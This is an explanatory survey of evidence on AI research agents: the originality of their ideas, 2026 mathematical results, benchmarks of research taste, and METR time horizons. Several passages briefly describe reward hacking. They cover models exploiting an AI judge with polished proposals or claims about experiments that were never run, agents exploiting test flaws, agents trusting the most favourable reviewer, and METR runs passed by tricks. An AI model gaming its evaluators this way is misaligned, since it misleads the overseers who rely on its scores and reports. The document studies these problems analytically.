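To measure closeness, Tang and Yang used an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar content get similar vectors. The similarity of two texts with vectors $x$ and $y$ is the cosine of the angle between them,

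$$\text{sim}(x,y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge. Tang and Yang found four patterns:

- AI ideas in the same research area were more alike (0.82 to 0.84) than human papers in that area (0.77).
- AI ideas stayed closer to their seed literature (0.92) than later human papers that cited at least two of the seed papers (0.88).
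- Published papers that closely resembled an AI idea had 50.4 citations on average, against 54.9 for papers from the same area and year.
- The research question already appeared in the seed literature for 85.1% of the ideas, but the methods did so for only 62.6%.

One set of seed papers, on learning from networks of linked data, included a method that uses random walks through the network and another called Polynormer. The agents proposed "PolyWalker", "PolyWalk-LR" and "PolyDiff-GNN", which combined methods from the papers without changing the research question.

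These measurements capture topic better than originality. An algorithm that solves an old problem in a new way could have almost the same abstract as an earlier paper, while a senseless proposal could resemble no earlier work. The cut-off between old and new is also debatable. Tang and Yang counted an idea's question or method as old if its similarity to an item in the seed papers exceeded 0.87. This rule classed "adaptive label smoothing" as new compared with "label smoothing", but "gradient-aware redistribution" as the same as "adaptive weight assignment". Many researchers would decide both cases the other way. The contrast between questions and methods is more reliable than the exact percentages, since Tang and Yang report that it holds at other cut-offs.

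The comparison with people isn't quite fair either. The authors of the later papers had read far more than five abstracts, had run experiments, and could take up topics that didn't exist when the seed papers appeared. The task itself also pulls ideas together. Suppose that two ideas each did nothing but average the vectors of five papers, that the two sets had no paper in common, and that any two of the ten papers had a similarity of 0.77. The two averages would then have a similarity of

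$$\frac{0.77}{(1 + 4 \times 0.77)/5} \approx 0.94.$$

Blending alone could therefore produce more crowding than Tang and Yang found. A fair test would be to ask human researchers for an idea based on the same five abstracts. Some of their ideas would probably fall in the crowded middle too.

The finding about citations is the weakest of the four. The difference is about 8%, and for The AI Scientist's framework it could be due to chance. In a larger version of the study, covering twelve scientific fields, a paper's citation record correlated only weakly (0.17) with that of its 20 nearest neighbours. The neighbours' record therefore explains less than 3% of the variation in citations.

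The larger version does answer the objection that the models were too small. Tang and Yang's first experiments used models with at most 35 billion parameters, but in the larger version they also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on some of the seed papers. GPT-5.4's ideas were more tightly clustered than those of any of the smaller models. Mathematics was the only one of the twelve fields where AI ideas were spread about as widely as human papers.

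### Open problems solved in 2026

Mathematics also has the strongest evidence for originality. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of results by AI systems or by people with heavy AI assistance. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of internal Claude models.

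Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. One counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, and a computer can sometimes find one by searching through a great many cases, but this kind of search can't account for most of the AI results. The comparison with human results is crude, since some counterexamples require an ingenious construction and some proofs are routine.

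Copying is also an unlikely explanation because the problems are famous. If rewording an existing paper were enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis, someone would have noticed. This argument is weaker for obscure problems. Thomas Bloom runs a website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, in some cases because a solution from years earlier had been found.

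The division of labour is unusually clear in one case from theoretical computer science. In a network where each link has a numerical weight, a minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects every point with the lowest total weight. The simplest method sorts the links by weight and adds them one at a time, skipping any that would close a loop, but the sorting is slow on large networks. Computer scientists had long known a method whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of links, but it relied on random choices, and for decades nobody found an equally fast method that didn't.

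Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song said that the main ideas of an algorithm they posted on 23 November came entirely from GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and that they verified, simplified and clarified those ideas. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports their account in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The account is easy to believe, because researchers have little reason to give away credit for their main ideas. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper on a related problem, already cites the algorithm and acknowledges the same model's help with some of its own proofs.

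That same day, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in the late 1970s. The conjecture is that no reasonably small sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with $n$ rows, Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as $\exp(c\,(\log n)^{4/3})$ for some constant $c$, and OpenAI's has the exponent 5/4 instead of 4/3. Both bounds grow faster than any fixed power of $n$. The different exponents suggest that the two models found different arguments.

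The best testimony that a model has invented something concerns a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released in October and a computer has checked. Subhash Khot proposed the conjecture in 2002. It implies that, for many optimisation problems, finding an answer even slightly better than known methods give is intractable. Proofs in this area often depend on a code, a redundant way of writing down a solution so that one can test it by reading only a few places. In Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), his wife Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, writes that her first impression is that the proof introduces a "completely new bizarre code", different from the two standard ones. She also found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help.

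Her judgment is better evidence than a reviewer's novelty score because she knew the existing codes well, and the proof shows that the new one works. The proof came out with 371 other results, and Aaronson thought that almost no one yet understood any of them. Hughes and colleagues require a system's output to be learnable as well as novel, and the construction will better meet that standard once people can explain it and use it elsewhere.

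Successes alone can't show how often a model has such ideas. When OpenAI published ten earlier results in August, it said each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows AI releases, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without solving them. A single original proof shows that a model can produce one, but people running a research programme that relies on agents for its ideas need to know how often agents produce original ones.

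### Solving a problem and posing one

The two bodies of evidence conflict partly because they involve different models and different amounts of work on each task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and Tang and Yang's agents wrote a proposal after a few exchanges at most. The mathematical results came from the strongest systems of 2026, which used far more computing power on each problem. If the 2024 study were repeated with GPT-6.2 Astra, the AI ideas might keep their lead after execution. However, the result for GPT-5.4 suggests that a stronger model doesn't automatically produce more varied ideas.

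A larger part of the conflict comes from whether ideas can be checked. A model with a proof checker can try strange ideas at little risk, since the checker rejects the ones that fail. An agent writing research proposals has no such filter. Si and colleagues tested whether models could tell the best-rated proposals from the worst-rated, and the most accurate model was right 53% of the time. Suppose one of 200 distinct proposals is excellent. A perfect checker would find it, but a judge that is right 53% of the time about good and bad proposals alike would pass about 94 of them. A random pick from those would be the excellent one about 0.6% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a random pick from all 200.

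The same kind of system can look inventive in one setting and conventional in another, partly because it can test its ideas in some settings and not in others. Strange ideas usually fail, so an agent that can't test its proposals does better to stay close to what has worked before. Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, writes that AI now outperforms most people at most intellectual tasks that are "well-defined enough to judge". In the ideation studies, however, systems had to produce ideas that even experts could barely judge.

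People also chose the question in each of the mathematical cases. Khot's conjecture was highly original. He saw that one unproved statement would explain why many problems that researchers had studied separately were hard, and the field spent two decades working out its consequences. The model supplied the proof. Posing smaller problems also takes work. Erdős stated some of his problems ambiguously, and according to Quanta Magazine, Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each before anyone could say whether a proposed solution answered it.

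The proofs and the ideation studies largely agree if new methods are considered separately from new questions. The agents in Tang and Yang's experiment changed the methods more often than the questions, and in mathematics the models found new methods for questions people had asked. The shadow evaluations fit this pattern too, since people wrote the questions and the experts found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable.

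Solving a hard problem involves posing many smaller ones, which is a good reason not to treat solving and framing as separate faculties. Whoever proves a long theorem has to decide which intermediate statements to aim for and which new objects to define. Nobody had asked the model for a new code, for example. But the large problem still guides these choices, since an intermediate statement is worth posing if it leads towards the theorem, and the finished proof shows whether it did. Someone who proposes a new field of study has no theorem to aim at, and may wait years to learn whether the proposal was any good.

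Boden's three kinds of creativity help clarify the remaining disagreement. Most of the ideas in Tang and Yang's study are combinations, as are the ideas in many human papers. The spanning-tree algorithm looks like exploration, since the problem and the rules for an acceptable answer stayed fixed while the model found an approach that people had missed for decades. It may also combine known techniques in clever ways, but such combinations can still be valuable and hard to find.

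It is harder to judge whether the new code is transformational. It might change what researchers in that area think possible, or it might turn out to be an awkward device that works once. Moshkovitz still thinks there may be a proof with a more natural code. Even if the new code changes the field's methods, it answers a question the field already had. None of the studies or results described here shows an agent replacing the question with a better one that researchers then adopted. Agents might be able to do this, but almost nobody has asked them to under conditions in which they could succeed.

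### Evidence that would settle the question

A better version of the execution study would do much to settle whether agents' ordinary research ideas are original. Current agents and experienced researchers would get the same reading, the same budget and enough time to test ideas before committing to one. Other people would then carry out the ideas, and experts would check both the human and AI work for uncredited sources. The judges would have to be people because, as *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) notes, earlier research found that AI-written reviews concentrate on technical validity and address novelty less than expert reviews do. If AI ideas were still rated more novel after execution and had no more uncredited sources than human ones, the case against their originality in everyday research would be weak.

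Mathematics needs a different test, because solving more problems is little evidence of an ability to frame new ones. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a collection of open problems for which a program can check any proposed answer. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a table of 668 rows and columns that contains only 1 and −1, and in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Finding one might take great ingenuity, but the problem specifies in advance what a solution looks like. A test of framing would give a model a body of results and ask it for a definition or a conjecture that organises them. Mathematicians would receive the model's proposals mixed with human ones, without knowing which were which, and the test would record which proposals other researchers took up.

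Such a test could take years. A quicker one might be to train a model only on text written before 2002, give it what was then known about approximation, and see whether it arrives at anything like Khot's conjecture. A success would be strong evidence of originality, but it would be hard to keep all later text out of the training data. A model restricted to older text might also be too weak for a failure to mean much.

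The supply of open problems will also provide evidence about whether agents' ideas are original. Willison quotes a warning on his weblog that good open problems are being "mined in a non-renewable fashion" and may become scarce. The stock that people have built up over centuries will shrink if agents can only answer questions. If agents can also pose good ones, a ranking like djbinder's should, some years from now, include problems that a model was the first to state.

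## Whether agents can judge which research is worth doing

A company whose agents can write thousands of proposals has to decide which ones deserve time and computing power. AI researchers usually make that choice before they see any results, and they call skill at it research judgement, or taste. *TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025), an early attempt to measure taste in language models, divides it into strategic taste, which is skill at choosing what to research, and tactical taste, which is skill at choosing how to research it. By late 2026 the best models could beat experts at some tactical work, but there was much less evidence that they had strategic taste.

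### Why judgement is hard to train

Developers teach models mathematics and coding largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. When results can be checked, for example against a known answer, developers call this training on verifiable rewards.

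Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, attribute the rapid progress in mathematics, coding and computer use to this kind of scoring, which is accurate and takes little compute. AI research mostly lacks it, since a single experiment may take days on a graphics processor. It takes even longer to learn whether a whole research direction was worthwhile, and experts may still disagree.

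A developer can fill the gap with a judge, a second model that rates proposals. Training then rewards a model for exploiting the judge's mistakes as well as for following its good judgements. *TIGER* (2026), a method for generating ideas that suit a particular researcher, includes safeguards against this. Without them, a model could earn high marks for polished descriptions, repackaged literature or claims about experiments that nobody ran. *Veritas* (2026) describes the same danger for agents that improve themselves against automatic tests, because they get better at exploiting any flaw in the test. The agents in the shadow evaluations went wrong in a similar way without such training, by trusting the most favourable AI reviewer.

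### The gap between producing and judging

A judge can be useful even if it couldn't have done the work itself, because recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. *Mind the Gap* (2024) calls this difference the generation–verification gap. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines the gap as positive when a judge picks a correct answer from several attempts more often than a single attempt is correct. If a model is right in 40% of single attempts but picks a right answer from eight attempts 55% of the time, a developer can raise its single-attempt accuracy towards 55% by training it on its own picks.

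The same reasoning applies to research proposals. Suppose a fraction $q$ of a model's proposals are good. A judge compares two at a time and, when only one is good, picks it with probability $a$. The chosen proposal is then good with probability

$$q' = q^2 + 2q(1-q)a = q + 2q(1-q)\left(a - \tfrac12\right).$$

Any judge that does better than chance therefore helps. If 10% of proposals are good, a judge that is right 60% of the time raises the share of good proposals to 11.8%, and one that is right 77% of the time raises it to 14.9%. If training reproduced each gain exactly, repeating the process would bring the share above half in 12 rounds with the weaker judge and in five with the stronger one.

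On this arithmetic, even a mediocre judge could close the gap if its mistakes were random, but they usually aren't. A judge that overrates confident writing does so consistently, so training produces more confident proposals and the judge's accuracy on them falls. Once $a$ drops below one half, further training makes the proposals worse. A judge is reliable enough only if it stays better than chance on proposals from a model trained on its judgements. Developers need new human judgements or the results of real experiments to check this.

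### TasteVal: choosing the next experiment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures tactical taste on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model being tested describes an experiment in words, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.8 carries it out, and the model reads the agent's report and decides what to try next. Every model works with the same coding agent, so differences in the models' coding skill should matter little.

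The tasks are secret, but Jaffe and Sherburn published an example they didn't use. The researcher has about five billion tokens (pieces of words) of raw web text in nine languages and must select 500 million of them to train a small model. The score is how well that model predicts clean text, averaged equally over the languages. The pool holds 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, so the researcher has to decide how often to repeat the Zulu text.

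Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts had the same coding agent as the models and the same limit of 40 hours of computing on one H100 graphics processor. They couldn't use AI to design or interpret experiments, but each was paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field beforehand. The best expert attempt on each task became the human baseline.

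The main measure is how much computing a researcher needs to reach a given score. Suppose the best expert finishes a task with 80 points after 40 hours, and an agent first reaches 80 points after 16 hours. The agent is then 2.5 times as efficient (40/16). If another agent has only 70 points after 40 hours, and the expert passed 70 after 10 hours, that agent's efficiency is 0.25 (10/40).

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an average efficiency 2.3 times the human baseline (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

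The quality of the final results improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. The two trends can differ because progress on a task usually flattens out. If the expert had 79 points after 20 hours and 80 after 40, an agent scoring 79 would have an efficiency of 0.5 and one scoring 80 would have an efficiency of 1, so a single extra point would double the measure. The three-month figure is still important for companies that are short of computing power, but it doesn't mean agents' discoveries become twice as good every three months.

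Jaffe and Sherburn also applied their trend to Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining progress. If AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people, the trend would satisfy the condition for most plausible values. If a third of the spending still went to human researchers, the trend would satisfy it only in the upper half of the range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. The result depends on full automation, which sceptics doubt.

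The agents also had a clear score to aim at, except on four tasks where Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and told the models only that a hidden score existed. On these tasks, Claude Opus 5's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison with the expert baseline is also unfair to the models, because the experts had seen their scores. Opus 5 often built its own test from public data similar to what it expected in the hidden test, which is part of what open-ended research requires.

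The transcripts show that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, a weakness that a clear score can hide. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the result varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 model submissions, and none contained an invented component. The experts' submissions didn't either, so the tasks probably didn't require one.

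### TASTE: ranking proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closer to measuring strategic taste by testing whether models could tell which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 questions, most of which were derived from real projects pitched to Anthropic's research fellows. Ten safety researchers then scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers for each question.

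At first the researchers agreed with each other about as often as expected by chance. Baig and colleagues then had them discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. To see whether this helped, the team compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair.

| Preferences compared, for proposals answering the same question | Agreement |
|---|---|
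| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least 2 points apart | 83% |

Discussion raised agreement only among judgements that the researchers said they were very confident about, perhaps because talking showed them which opinions they could defend. That result rests on just 18 pairs of proposals.

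Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers had disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work, both of which conversation can fix. But 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about how AI systems would behave, such as whether a technique would generalise, and 21% came from different views on how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility. Experiments might settle some disputes about expectations, but not disputes about how much novelty should count.

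The final benchmark has 92 comparisons among 50 proposals. Baig and colleagues kept only comparisons where one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They estimate human accuracy at 77% by drawing a score for each proposal from researchers in the other discussion pair. On the 50 comparisons where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

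Claude Fable 5 did best, scoring 60% at maximum effort and 48% when set to reason briefly, so longer reasoning seems to have helped. No other model was clearly better than chance. With only 92 comparisons, each model's figure is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

Fable 5's errors were systematic. It was right on 69% of the 74 comparisons between proposals that answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18. Models tended to favour whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although they were told not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models did 17 percentage points better on those comparisons. Developers could correct this bias, but training against an uncorrected judge would mostly teach a model to echo the question.

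The comparison with people also has weaknesses. The researchers had discussed the proposals before giving their final scores, while each model judged alone. Baig and colleagues selected comparisons on which people were likely to agree. The benchmark shows that models don't share these researchers' preferences, but it can't show whose preferences would lead to better research, because nobody carried out the proposals.

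### Predicting which idea will work

Jiaxin Wen, who later led the experiment with nine agents at Anthropic, worked on a test that uses experimental results instead of opinions. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of methods that the same paper had compared, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safeguards. A model read descriptions of both methods and predicted which had done better on most of that paper's benchmarks. The test set contained 1,585 pairs, each with at least one idea published after the model's training data ended.

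GPT-4.1 was right on 51.9% of the pairs, even when it could search earlier papers. After training on 6,000 older pairs, it reached 77%. Wen, Si and colleagues also recruited 25 specialists in language processing and had five of them judge each of 45 difficult pairs. The specialists' majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while the trained model was right on 29 (64.4%). Counting only the best specialist on each topic, chosen after the results were known, raised the human score to 60%.

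Seven pairs is a small margin, and the specialists spent about nine minutes on each answer, much less than they would spend before starting a project. The published record is also selective, since papers usually report new methods that beat older ones. A model could therefore score well by picking whichever idea looked newer, but the model tested was about as accurate when the older idea had won. It was also right 63.6% of the time on unpublished ideas from Si and colleagues' execution study.

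Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a model with eight billion parameters to predict which research idea would score higher on a benchmark. It was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without this training. Because the outcomes were already known, they could also train a version on verifiable rewards, which gave reasons for its predictions and was right 71.35% of the time. One part of research judgement can therefore be trained much as mathematics is. But the model learns only which method scores higher, not whether the benchmark measures anything important or whether a failed experiment would have taught researchers more than a successful one.

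*TastyBench* used citations as a closer proxy for importance. Mahajan and colleagues took 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models and ranked them by how quickly they gathered citations. Models then compared short descriptions of the papers' ideas and were scored on how closely the resulting ranking matched the citation ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly.

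It is hard to say whether the models or the measure failed. No person attempted the task, so nobody knows what a good score would be. The papers all had at least 20 citations, which removed most of the obvious failures that good taste should help avoid. Citations also depend on things that a description of an idea leaves out, such as the laboratory's fame, the timing and whether the code was easy to use. A negative result that saves other groups months of work may get few citations.

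*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) reports that a model trained on pairs of papers with different citation records could predict which would be cited more, including for later papers and unfamiliar fields. Citations, like experimental results, are therefore partly predictable by a model trained on enough examples. But if a developer uses such a judge to train a model that proposes research, that model learns to suggest what other researchers will cite, which may be what they are already working on.

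### Why the results differ

The main tests gave the models different information and judged them by different standards.

| Test | What the model does | What counts as success | Best AI result | Human result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | Chooses experiments and sees each result | Reaching a score with less computing | 2.3 times the baseline | 1 (best attempt) |
| TASTE | Picks the better of two proposals | Agreement with a confident expert | 60% | 77% (estimate) |
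| Wen, Si and colleagues | Picks the idea that worked better | Published results | 64.4% on the pairs that experts judged | 48.9% |
| TastyBench | Ranks papers by their ideas | Speed of citation | Weak | Not measured |

Claude Opus 5 was slightly more efficient than the best experts on four of the TasteVal tasks but did no better than chance on TASTE. The most likely explanation is that only TasteVal gives feedback. A researcher in TasteVal who chooses badly can see a poor score within hours and change course, so learning quickly can make up for a weak first guess. In TASTE, a model has to rank proposals from their text alone.

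Foster and colleagues at Meta tested how much a little feedback helps in choosing which changes to a program an agent should try. Their agent generated 15 possible changes at each step, and a judge chose which one to run. With a random choice, the agent's average score after 24 hours was 0.684. A judge that only read the candidates raised it to 0.711, and one that could first run small pilot experiments raised it to 0.729. Running every candidate in full and keeping the best, without counting the extra computing, gave 0.748. Reading alone achieved about 40% of the gain from running every candidate, and pilot experiments about 70%. With either judge, the agent matched the 24-hour random-choice score in roughly 15 hours.

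Agents do worse when they have to choose experiments before seeing any results. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six models propose five small experiments at a time, based on a recent paper, and rank them. A separate agent then ran all of them. Three AI auditors named the most valuable experiment in each set, and it was the model's own first choice 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But taking the experiment the model had written down first worked about as well. The models proposed useful experiments, with 194 of the 415 judged sound, valuable and new, but there was little sign that they could identify which ones to run first.

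Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, found that the weakness extends to methods. They gave models the literature up to the end of 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of the models' proposals with papers published in 2026. The proposals often took up the same problems as the papers but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which ideas came from AI rated the AI proposals furthest below the papers on expected chance of success. Proposals that resembled no human paper did worst, so they were probably weaker ideas, not opportunities people had missed. The comparison favours people, since researchers normally test an approach before publishing it.

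The choice of question remains the hardest part of research to assess. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) had graders compare AI proposals for studies of American politics with condensed versions of papers by the political scientist Jim Snyder. The graders preferred the study designs of almost all the leading models released in 2026 but often found the AI's questions less valuable. But the human graders didn't consistently agree on which questions were good. A model can't learn a standard that its graders don't agree on, and its low marks for questions may partly reflect their individual tastes.

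### A test with a fixed budget

Kanke proposes a more direct test, in which an agent divides a fixed research budget among its own experiments and can reallocate the money after the first results. Human researchers would get the same budget. Each experiment an agent funded would leave less money for the others, so its judgements would have consequences.

The organisers would also need to run a random sample of the experiments that the agents and the people rejected. Otherwise a researcher who turned down the best idea would look as good as one who never had it. Experts could rate the results without knowing who had chosen each project, then rate them again two years later, when it would be clearer which projects had led to further work. If the agents' choices held up as well as those of experienced researchers, including on projects with no agreed score, it would be hard to argue that agents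 lack research judgement.

Testing whether training can close the gap would require a separate experiment. A developer could train a model to write proposals that an AI judge scores highly, then pay researchers to carry out proposals from before and after the training. The judge would be good enough to train on if the quality of the finished work rose along with the scores. If only the scores rose, the model would have learned to write higher-scoring proposals that don't lead to better research.

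Both experiments depend on experts agreeing about finished research more often than the safety researchers in TASTE first agreed about proposals, which was 53% of the time. If experts agreed no more often after seeing the results, neither experiment could show whether agents choose better or worse than people.

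## How long agents can work without a person

An agent that can't tell when its work has gone wrong needs someone to watch it, so poor judgement also limits how long it can run alone. The best-known measure of unaided work is METR's time horizon, which measures a task's difficulty by how long it would take a person. In November 2026 the strongest models had a horizon of about a working week on METR's tasks. At OpenAI, agents finished fewer than half of the researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks without help. Both figures can be right because the two organisations looked at very different tasks.

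### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR first measures how long tasks take people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals with about five years' experience attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one person needed two hours and another needed eight, the task would count as four hours long. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can score the result.

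An agent attempts every task six times. METR's staff check for runs in which the agent got a passing score by a trick, and then fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. If $t$ is the length of a task and $h$ is the 50% horizon, the predicted chance of success is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta \log_2 (h/t)}},$$

where $\beta$ is the slope, or how quickly success falls off each time the task doubles in length. At $t = h$ the formula gives exactly one half.

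Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is the length at which

$$0.6 \times \log_2 (16/t) = \ln 4 \approx 1.39.$$

This gives $\log_2(16/t) \approx 2.31$. The task has to be 2.31 doublings shorter than 16 hours, or about 3.2 hours long. The same curve gives the other values in the table.

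| Length of task for a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 99% |
| 30 minutes | 95% |
| 3.2 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 31% |

An agent with a horizon of two working days would therefore be reliable enough to work unchecked only on very short tasks. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

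The 50% figure is an average, and success rates may vary widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew which third a task belonged to could delegate much more safely than the average suggests.

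A time horizon also differs from the time an agent spends running. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a 16-hour horizon might need only an afternoon for a task that takes a person 16 hours.

METR also excludes work that splits into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

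### METR's update of November 2026

METR originally found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January revision with more tasks, put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, a little over four months. Claude Opus 4.5 then had the longest horizon in the new data, at 5 hours and 20 minutes.

Horizons then grew faster than METR's staff expected. In January, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By March, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that the forecast already felt much too conservative. In May, METR added a warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

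*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR on 20 November, reports tests of public models on skills that matter for speeding up AI research. The new test set includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended tasks. On this set, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete work that takes a person about a week, and the length of task that models can complete has been doubling every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

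A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase per year. If that continued, the best models in November 2027 would complete about half of the tasks that take a person ten weeks. A working week is near the top of the range Cotra gave in January, but METR has since changed the tasks, so the comparison is only rough.

Models did much worse on open-ended tasks. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its researchers rated none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

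Models have improved on the design task. METR rates Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while the models of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can meet METR's bar without being useful. A doubling time can't be calculated from ratings in words. METR's Matt Putz told *MIT Technology Review* that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

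### Why long horizons are hard to measure

METR needs tasks that an agent fails as well as tasks it completes to estimate the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Once a model completes nearly everything, the 50% point lies beyond the longest tasks, and the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length. Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 would be no better than Opus 4.5 at the lower end, and at the upper end it would already have passed the working week that METR reported eight months later for newer models.

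Adding longer tasks is the obvious remedy, but timing people on them is slow. Timing three people on each of 30 ten-week tasks, for example, would take 36,000 hours of skilled work, or about 18 years for one person, and the models would have improved by the time the results were ready. METR has mostly used estimates instead. Of the 228 tasks in the January set, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those 31. The human times in the November set are also mostly estimates.

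*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates how much errors in the measured human completion times affect the models' time horizons. METR treats each time as exact and leaves out people who tried a task and failed. These people would often have needed the longest, so excluding them makes tasks look shorter than they are. Counting them raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported horizon of 40 hours could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

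The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. An error that stretches all task lengths by the same factor stretches all horizons by that factor too, so growth from one model to the next stays the same. An error that increases with difficulty would change the growth. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look too short, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

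Doublings of the time horizon are also not all equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 models, finds that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but that difficulty climbs steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth between GPT-4, at under four minutes, and the models of early 2025, at about an hour, was easier to achieve than it looked. This can't explain the gains of 2026, which all came well above 30 minutes.

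Together, these checks support the rapid trend much better than they support any single horizon. "About a week" is a reasonable estimate for the best models on this kind of task, but the true figure could easily be two days or two weeks.

### What happened inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published two studies of how its own researchers use agents. In the first, published on 6 September, it defined its "research intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In early 2026, researchers corrected or redirected the agent in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Gear Live (2026) quotes the company as writing that agents need "significant human steering", especially as tasks get more complex.

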